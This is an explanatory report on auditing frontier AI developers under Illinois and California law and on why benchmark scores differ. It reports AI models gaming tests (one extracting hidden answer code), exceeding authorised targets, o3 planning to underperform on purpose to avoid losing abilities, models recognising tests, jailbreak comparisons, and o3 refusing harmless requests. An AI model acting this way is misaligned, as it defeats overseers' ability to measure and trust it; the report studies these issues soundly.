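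Ho and his colleagues accepted the result at first. They were planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and surrounding King County, and wanted to use hospital admissions to measure the effect. They calculated that admissions varied too much by chance to reliably reveal even a 20% fall, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to see why that study had succeeded. Jin and Leslie had used five years of hospital records. Ho and his colleagues obtained 26 years, and added data on the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

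The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before restaurant grading began. Its main cause appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers introduced stricter testing and vaccination, and infections fell across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their rules on restaurant grades, such as neighbouring Orange County.

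| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the same statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced grades in 1998, and found an equally large apparent effect.

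The model used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. It wrongly assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-borne admissions fell by about a fifth in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8–9% in both.

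The grades therefore had almost no effect when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. The original model would instead average the two trends outside Los Angeles into a single fall of about 5%. The change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles would then seem 15 points lower than that average, and the change in other digestive admissions 14 points higher. Together, these gaps would look like a large benefit from the grades.

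Correcting this flaw by using the rest of California as the comparison shrank the estimated effect by a third to a half. The effect became statistically insignificant when Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, a common food-borne infection that the original study had left out.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a marked fall compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might have made restaurants safer across the region.

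Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt that it did. Foodborne illness began to fall in 1994, well before grading started. Inspectors visited each of Los Angeles's more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, yet the model used to estimate the effect of grading showed a full effect in the first three months of 1998. It also showed an equally large effect in the rest of Southern California, where one would expect the effect to be weaker and come later.

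The outbreak therefore explains most of the fall much better than the grades do, but this does not prove the grades had no effect on health. Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier summary that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. The King County trial is more informative because it introduced grades at random. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, who helped design it, the trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness and found no evidence of any health benefit.

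Nobody in this dispute re-examined the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the grades may still have changed where people ate. The Transparency Policy Project still cites the fall in hospital admissions, but it also notes evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

The first evaluations of AI reporting laws could make the same mistake as the restaurant study. New York's duties begin in January 2027, after a year in which AI agents broke into outside companies. If break-ins fall in 2027, supporters may credit the law, but the Hugging Face attack had already given developers strong reasons to control their agents better. Researchers would not have much chance of telling the two explanations apart without incident records that start well before the law and are collected the same way throughout.

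## Illinois's yearly audit and the question of who checks the report

AI developers write their own safety reports, much as nursing homes supply some of the figures behind their own star ratings. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2028. No other state had required a yearly audit of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). However, each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client.

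### What the auditor has to examine

SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that passes that threshold after the audit requirement takes effect has 90 days before it must hire an auditor.

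Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10. Section 10 covers the safety framework, the reports published with each model, the confidential summaries of risk from internal use and the reasons for any redactions. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes that ban seriously would have to check both that the developer published a system card and that its claims are true.

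Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But that duty is in another section of the law, and the auditor has to look for missed reports only if the developer commits to reporting incidents in its own framework.

The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

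None of this requires the auditor to test a model. The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not expressly mention the models. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench. The auditor could confirm that figure from the company's records without finding out that the model would have solved 25 with more time, and readers would still underestimate the model.

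A developer with a vague framework can also pass the audit easily, just as it can avoid penalties in California.

### Who sees the audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, under much the same rules as in California.

The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the same redacted copy, and the Act does not entitle them to more on request. A separate clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given that state's Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to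 the California Legislature's summary. An earlier version of SB 53 included audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The Illinois Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so one company's report might appear in March and another's in November, after both have replaced their best models. Developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which will help researchers collect them. But the European platform reports showed that companies can use the same file format and still count different things.

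The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly. Large developers must pay the cost of administering the law, so Illinois may avoid the shortage of enforcement money that the FDA cited when it refused to send more letters about missing trial results.

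It is less clear whether New York will require an audit when its law takes effect in January 2027. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York developers need a single audit when they first become large enough for the law to cover them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law". Latham & Watkins is probably more reliable, since WTOP misstates Illinois's property damage threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion.

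| Law or proposal | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yearly compliance audit | Developer | Unredacted report on request |
| California SB 53, in force | None required | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | Developer | Redacted report |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Continuing assessment by licensed verifiers | Possibly the state | Unredacted findings |

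### Why an auditor might go easy on a developer

Illinois has some protections against biased audits. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But these rules don't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year.

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. After the first audit, it expects to earn another $8 million. If an honest but critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, that report costs the auditor $2.4 million on average, more than the fee for the audit itself. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to soften its findings even if the developer makes no threats and breaks no laws.

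The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. An accountant with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but a specialist firm might have only three large AI developers as customers. The Act also does not address auditors leaving to work for a company they have audited.

Evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" and want the labs to keep working with them, according to the California news organisation CalMatters. A developer can therefore influence an evaluator without paying it, because the developer controls access to its models and to information about them. METR said in 2025 that it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, according to *California Needs AI Law to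 Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they would commit to third-party monitoring, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. A company that volunteers for monitoring can still choose its evaluators and how much to show them. Either company could make its promise binding by writing it into its safety framework, because SB 53 penalises developers that do not follow their own frameworks.

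### California's new verifiers

California began setting up outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which will assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These auditors will assess compliance with state law. A State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described the verifiers as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a developer goes beyond the legal minimum.

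Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. Developers might still do so to reassure customers, but a company with bad results can decline, which is also the weakness of voluntary disclosure.

Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the work and consider making outside checks compulsory. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on placing verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, and on having them check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that the law already requires. The state must publish its application criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and finish its main work on the auditor register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

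California's Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with four outside experts. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into test procedures, get enough access to the models to run them, and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. A verifier could therefore retest the hacking model in the Cybench example with more time and give the state the result even if it was not made public.

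The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, because they could lose every customer over one dishonest report.

The agency also recommends giving developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and requiring them to report more kinds of incident. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give regulators some information about the models that companies use only internally.

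These recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but he does not mention verifiers in his statement as quoted by CalMatters. Anthropic has welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation.

### Should the state assign the verifiers?

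The agency's most important proposal for keeping verifiers independent is that California consider assigning evaluations to them itself. If officials decide who checks OpenAI next year, a verifier cannot lose that work by displeasing OpenAI this year. In the earlier example, the expected cost to the verifier of an honest report would fall from $2.4 million to about zero.

Even if the state assigned verifiers, a developer could still hand over records slowly or in a form that is hard to use. Verifiers would also depend on the state for work, so they might go easy on a developer that officials favour or be too harsh on one that officials have sued. Random assignment among qualified verifiers would reduce this risk, but it could send a biology specialist to examine a hacking test.

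Other reforms may be needed as well. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment on audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had their work re-checked. The same auditors experienced all three changes, so the experiment cannot show what assignment would achieve alone. California's agency recommends licensing and suggests assignment, but a state that adopted only these two would be trying a different set of reforms from Gujarat's.

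Re-checking audits matters because the threat of losing a licence is weak if nobody discovers bad audits. But with so few developers, each verifier may do only a few audits, so random re-checks are less likely to include its work. If officials re-checked one audit in five at random, a verifier that did ten audits would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked, compared with 36% for a verifier that did two. The state could afford to re-check a larger share because there would be so few audits.

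Audits may be particularly difficult to re-check in Illinois. To protect its secrets, a developer there can require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. An official who later doubted the audit might have no working papers to examine and would need the developer's cooperation to repeat it.

### Objections to compulsory audits

These restrictions make sense because an auditor may learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and an evaluator that works with several developers would be an attractive target for hackers. On-site work reduces the danger, which is a reason to place verifiers inside laboratories. But verifiers who work beside a developer's staff all year may become friendlier with them, so the state would have to rotate them periodically.

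Another worry is that there are too few competent auditors. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. His answer is fairly convincing for Illinois, where a handful of companies will each need one compliance audit a year. Accountants know how to check whether a company reviewed a document on time or gave an executive the authority it promised. California's plan would need many more people who can test a frontier model, and continuing assessment would keep them busy all year.

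The experts a state might hire often move between developers, research groups and government, which makes independence harder to secure. Tino Cuéllar, who responded to the November recommendations for Anthropic, had earlier helped Ziosi and others write the Carnegie Endowment's report on verifying developers' claims. This is not improper, but a state that excluded everyone with such ties might have few experts left to hire.

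Cost is a weaker objection. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share from OpenAI or Anthropic. Testing at every stage of development would cost more and might delay releases. California's agency would add a surcharge to auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make thorough audits slightly more expensive for a purpose unrelated to auditing.

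The most serious objection is that auditors have no settled standard to apply. TechNet, an association of technology executives, told Illinois lawmakers that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That is enough to decide whether a developer published a report, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether the report adequately described a model's risks.

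### Audits under federal proposals

A federal law could give every state's auditors the same standard. Congress has not yet passed the FRONTIER Act or any other bill that would require independent audits. Some of the bipartisan proposals would also create ways to suspend dangerous models, according to Tam.

Illinois's emergency management agency can let developers comply with federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A weaker federal audit would therefore not replace the Illinois one unless Congress overrode state law.

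The federal government currently relies on promises from companies. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face no legal penalty under it.

California's recommendations would address TechNet's objection more directly because the state would set the standards. However, each licensed verifier would write its own test procedures. If one verifier gave a model ten attempts at each hacking exercise and another gave it one, both could follow the state's standard and act independently, but their scores would not be comparable.

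## Why one AI model gets several scores, and how scores can be linked

Two careful testers can give the same AI model very different scores. In 2026, one OpenAI model's result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the testers treated cheating. Another model's score rose from 63% to nearly 100% when the testers changed the software around it. A law that requires developers to report their test results will not make them comparable unless it also deals with choices like these.

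### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit evaluator, gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model takes, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

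METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
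|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate varies so much because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. Counting the cheating attempts as failures lowers that length. If METR counts them as successes, Sol has few failures left, and the curve crosses 50% at a length far beyond that of the longest task in the test. If METR leaves them out, it has no data for some long tasks, so the confidence interval becomes extremely wide.

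METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard rule measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can achieve by any means, though a trick that works on a test may be useless on a real project.

### 63% or nearly 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

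| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a process called compaction.

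OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had explained why this matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

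The harness's effect depends on the other settings, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for it. Switching from the standard harness to the other one raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort but by 80 points at low effort, because more reasoning helped a great deal in the standard harness and hardly at all in the other.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness compares different companies' models under equal conditions, while OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings people use in practice. Both positions are reasonable, and the more useful score depends on the reader's purpose. A buyer who will use OpenAI's own software needs the score obtained with practical settings. A regulator comparing OpenAI with Google might prefer the standard-harness score, although equal conditions can still favour a company whose models are less affected by losing their usual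 memory.

It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it published the comparison too. Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead was still large, but it was 55 points instead of 92.

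### Eight reasons why scores differ

Test results differ for at least eight reasons, including the harness and the scoring rule. The table gives an example of each, drawn from the sources above, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

| What differs | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and version | GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's public games and on its leaderboard | 13.3% and 7.8% |
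| Harness | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort | 62.7% and 98.6% |
| Elicitation and budget | GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, at low and maximum effort | 17.5% and 62.7% |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 11.3 and over 270 hours |
| Safeguards on or off | How often GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target | 48% with production safeguards off |
| Leaked test items | Tasks GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible | 31 of 500, or up to 6.2 points |
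| Faulty items | SWE-bench Verified tasks with serious faults | About 82 of 500 |
| Recognising a test | GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment | Effect on the score unknown |

A test with a single name can have several versions. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, has 500 tasks, but the research group Epoch AI uses only the 484 it has validated on its own computers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%, but it would score between 79.3% and 82.6% on Epoch's version, depending on how many of the 16 omitted tasks it had solved. Epoch also made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so readers should be careful when comparing its scores from before and after.

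The number of attempts can matter more than either. A model with a 20% chance of solving a hacking exercise on each attempt has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

Safeguards have the opposite effect on many tests of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI says that Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards" and that Astra did so in 0%. These figures compare two models, so they do not measure the effect of the safeguards, and OpenAI states the condition only for Sol. If Astra's safeguards were on, part of the improvement came from them rather than from the model.

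### Leaked and faulty questions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how test questions become unreliable. The tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so the answers may be in the models' training data. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

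One task required an option called "edit_only", which was not clearly specified in the problem description. GPT-5.2 passed partly because of prior knowledge of the software's history. Its reasoning named the option and roughly which version had introduced it.

OpenAI also had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Others checked for three repairs when the description mentioned only one. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark.

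If faults make about 82 tasks almost impossible to pass honestly, an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. Above about 84%, a model with a higher score may remember more of the leaked answers rather than program better. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

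OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tasks, and three experts reviewed each task. It is rather worrying that so many faults survived. A regulator that adopts a test will need to keep auditing it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment, but nobody has measured how much this changed its score.

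The direction of the error depends on the test. In one scenario described by OpenAI (2025), the testers led o3 to believe that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored highly. Its reasoning included a plan to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, which would make it look less capable. In a safety test, a model that suspects someone is watching may instead behave better than usual.

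METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers cannot rule this out in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, since they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How large a difference could be chance

Even if two laboratories agreed on all these choices, their scores would still vary by luck, because a test contains only a sample of the tasks it could have included. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

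standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the model's success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. At 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 6.9 points, and it must be nearly twice that, about 14 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 400 tasks, 7 points would be enough.

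Running two models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one solves 60 of 100 tasks and the other solves 70. If each laboratory drew its own tasks, the difference could easily be luck. But suppose both models faced the same tasks, and the second solved 12 that the first missed, while the first solved only 2 that the second missed. Luck would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time.

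*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reader who sees that one model scored 64% and another 61% usually cannot tell whether the difference is due to chance.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Having the same people test rival models removes some of these differences. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on the same day. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, so the results apply to the models rather than the finished products.

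In Anthropic's main test, one Claude model played the user and invented difficult situations, and another scored the conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) averaged the misuse scores over about 1,250 long conversations. The paper found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too much.

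OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at obeying a company's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. After reading many of the responses marked as failures, OpenAI concluded that most of that gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which had counted some polite refusals as failures.

The companies used different tests, and both found that o3 resisted misuse better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did, which makes the finding fairly convincing. But both warned, with good reason, against precise comparisons between their models.

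Anthropic built its text-only harness for Claude. The harness did not use OpenAI's usual method for giving models tools or keep their hidden reasoning between turns. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. A separate test of secret sabotage used each company's built-in method for tools but still discarded hidden reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded more often, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model could work under these conditions. An unsuitable harness can therefore make a model look safer by making it less competent.

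OpenAI's tests had a different bias. For one test, people searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models disobey, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to every model. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on model A and keep the 50 that it fails. Model A fails all 50 because of how they were chosen. Model B may fail only 10 of them, even if testers could have found 50 other prompts that B fails. Anthropic similarly designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. For a fair comparison, testers would need to search equally hard for each model's weaknesses.

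The hallucination tests, which asked factual questions without allowing web search, show how a scoring rule can determine which model wins. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models usually attempted an answer. On one of the tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Each is right on half the questions it answers, so the bold model wins if the score counts only right answers and loses if it counts only wrong ones.

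| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Bold model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 15% | 50% | Bold |
| Share of questions answered wrongly | 15% | 50% | Cautious |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 50% | 50% | Neither |

A hospital might prefer the cautious model, while a quiz writer might prefer the bold one. No statistical method can determine which rule a safety report should use.

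### Joint tests by governments

Government institutes have an advantage over the companies because they do not sell a competing model. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. On the American institute's set of 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of only four exercises, although both models faced the same ones. The British institute used a different set, including some of its own private exercises, so readers can't combine the results into a single hacking score.

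An international network of such institutes published the results of a larger exercise on AI agents in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cyberattacks. The institutes tested several models on public benchmarks, mainly to learn how to run such tests consistently, so the exercise was less useful for deciding which model was safest.

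### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Identical procedures don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. A reasoning benchmark might instead measure whether a model has memorised similar questions or can format its answer as required.

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that benchmark designers often neglect this problem. Only 53% of the articles it examined gave evidence that their test was valid. Most defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, especially for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

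A reasonable test can mislead. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these questions and still fail at similar problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define what they want to measure, choose representative tasks, test separately for skills they don't mean to measure, such as formatting, check for leaked questions and analyse the mistakes models make.

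The review covers papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it leaves out many of the private tests that developers base their safety decisions on. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.52 where 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that most benchmarks have some weakness.

Researchers can partly check whether a test measures what it is meant to by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests of mathematical reasoning measure the same ability, their results should be more closely related to each other than to results from tests of other abilities. If a hacking test ranked models exactly as a general knowledge test did, it would tell a regulator little about hacking in particular.

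### Putting different tests on one scale

If two tests measure the same ability, researchers can compare models that took different ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method that Epoch AI uses for its index of model capabilities. It assumes that

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's ability and *D* is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and it depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The method adjusts scores for the difficulty of the test, much as statisticians adjust hospital death rates for how sick the patients were.

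Suppose laboratory A reports 73% on test X, and laboratory B reports 50% on test Y. A's score may be higher only because Y is harder. Someone can check this by running the same fixed model, called an anchor model, on both tests.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 50% | 27% |
| Laboratory A's model | 73% | Not tested |
| Laboratory B's model | Not tested | 50% |

We set α to 1 for both tests. Only differences between ability and difficulty matter, so we can set the anchor's ability to 0. The anchor scored 50% on X, so X also has a difficulty of 0. It scored 27% on Y, and σ(−1) is about 27%, so *C* − *D* is about −1 and Y has a difficulty of about 1.

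A's 73% on X means an ability of about 1, because σ(1) is 73%. B's 50% on Y means that its ability equals the test's difficulty, which is also 1. The two models are about equally capable, although their reported scores differ by 23 points.

Linking adds uncertainty, however, because chance affects both of the anchor model's scores as well as B's. The method predicts that B's model would score 73% on test X, but with 100 tasks per test, the 95% range runs from about 57% to 85%. More anchor models and longer tests would narrow this range.

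Ho and colleagues applied the method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. They fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and estimated all the other values together. Most pairs of models had not been tested on all the same benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to link the whole set. GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, which fits most people's experience of them.

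### What an anchor cannot fix

An anchor must score in the middle range on both tests. If it fails everything on test Y, researchers learn that Y is hard but not how hard. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. As models improve, testers therefore need to add stronger anchors while the old ones still work, so that both sets take the same tests for a time.

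The anchor also gives a developer a new way to improve its result. Suppose the anchor would score 50% on test Y in a suitable harness, but laboratory B runs it in a poor one and gets 27%. Test Y now seems to have a difficulty of 1 instead of 0, and the estimated ability of B's own model rises from 0 to 1 even though its score has not changed. This could happen without any intention to deceive, since engineers know their own models best and may put less effort into testing the anchor. An independent tester should therefore run the anchor, or at least check the result.

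A related problem arises if test Y's questions leaked after the anchor model was trained. Newer models' scores would rise because they had memorised answers, while the anchor's score would be unaffected, so the method would overestimate the newer models' ability.

### One number for capability, but not for safety

The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false, but the assumption works quite well for capabilities because a model that is good at one demanding test is usually good at others. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their predictions explained about 81% of the variation in scores.

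The exceptions matter to anyone who buys a model for one purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A regulator interested in biological weapons would have the same problem with a general index, because a developer may have specifically strengthened or weakened a model's ability in that area.

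The assumption is much weaker for safety behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were among the best at following a company's instructions and made few false statements, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3. Anthropic's tests found that o3 resisted misuse well but refused harmless requests more often than the other models. A single safety score would have to average these results, and different ways of averaging them would rank different models first.

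Safety tests don't have the same order of difficulty for every model. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rewritten as questions about the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted these better but was sometimes vulnerable to encoded requests. The formula gives each test one difficulty for all models, so it can't describe a jailbreak that is hard for one company's model to resist and easy for another's.

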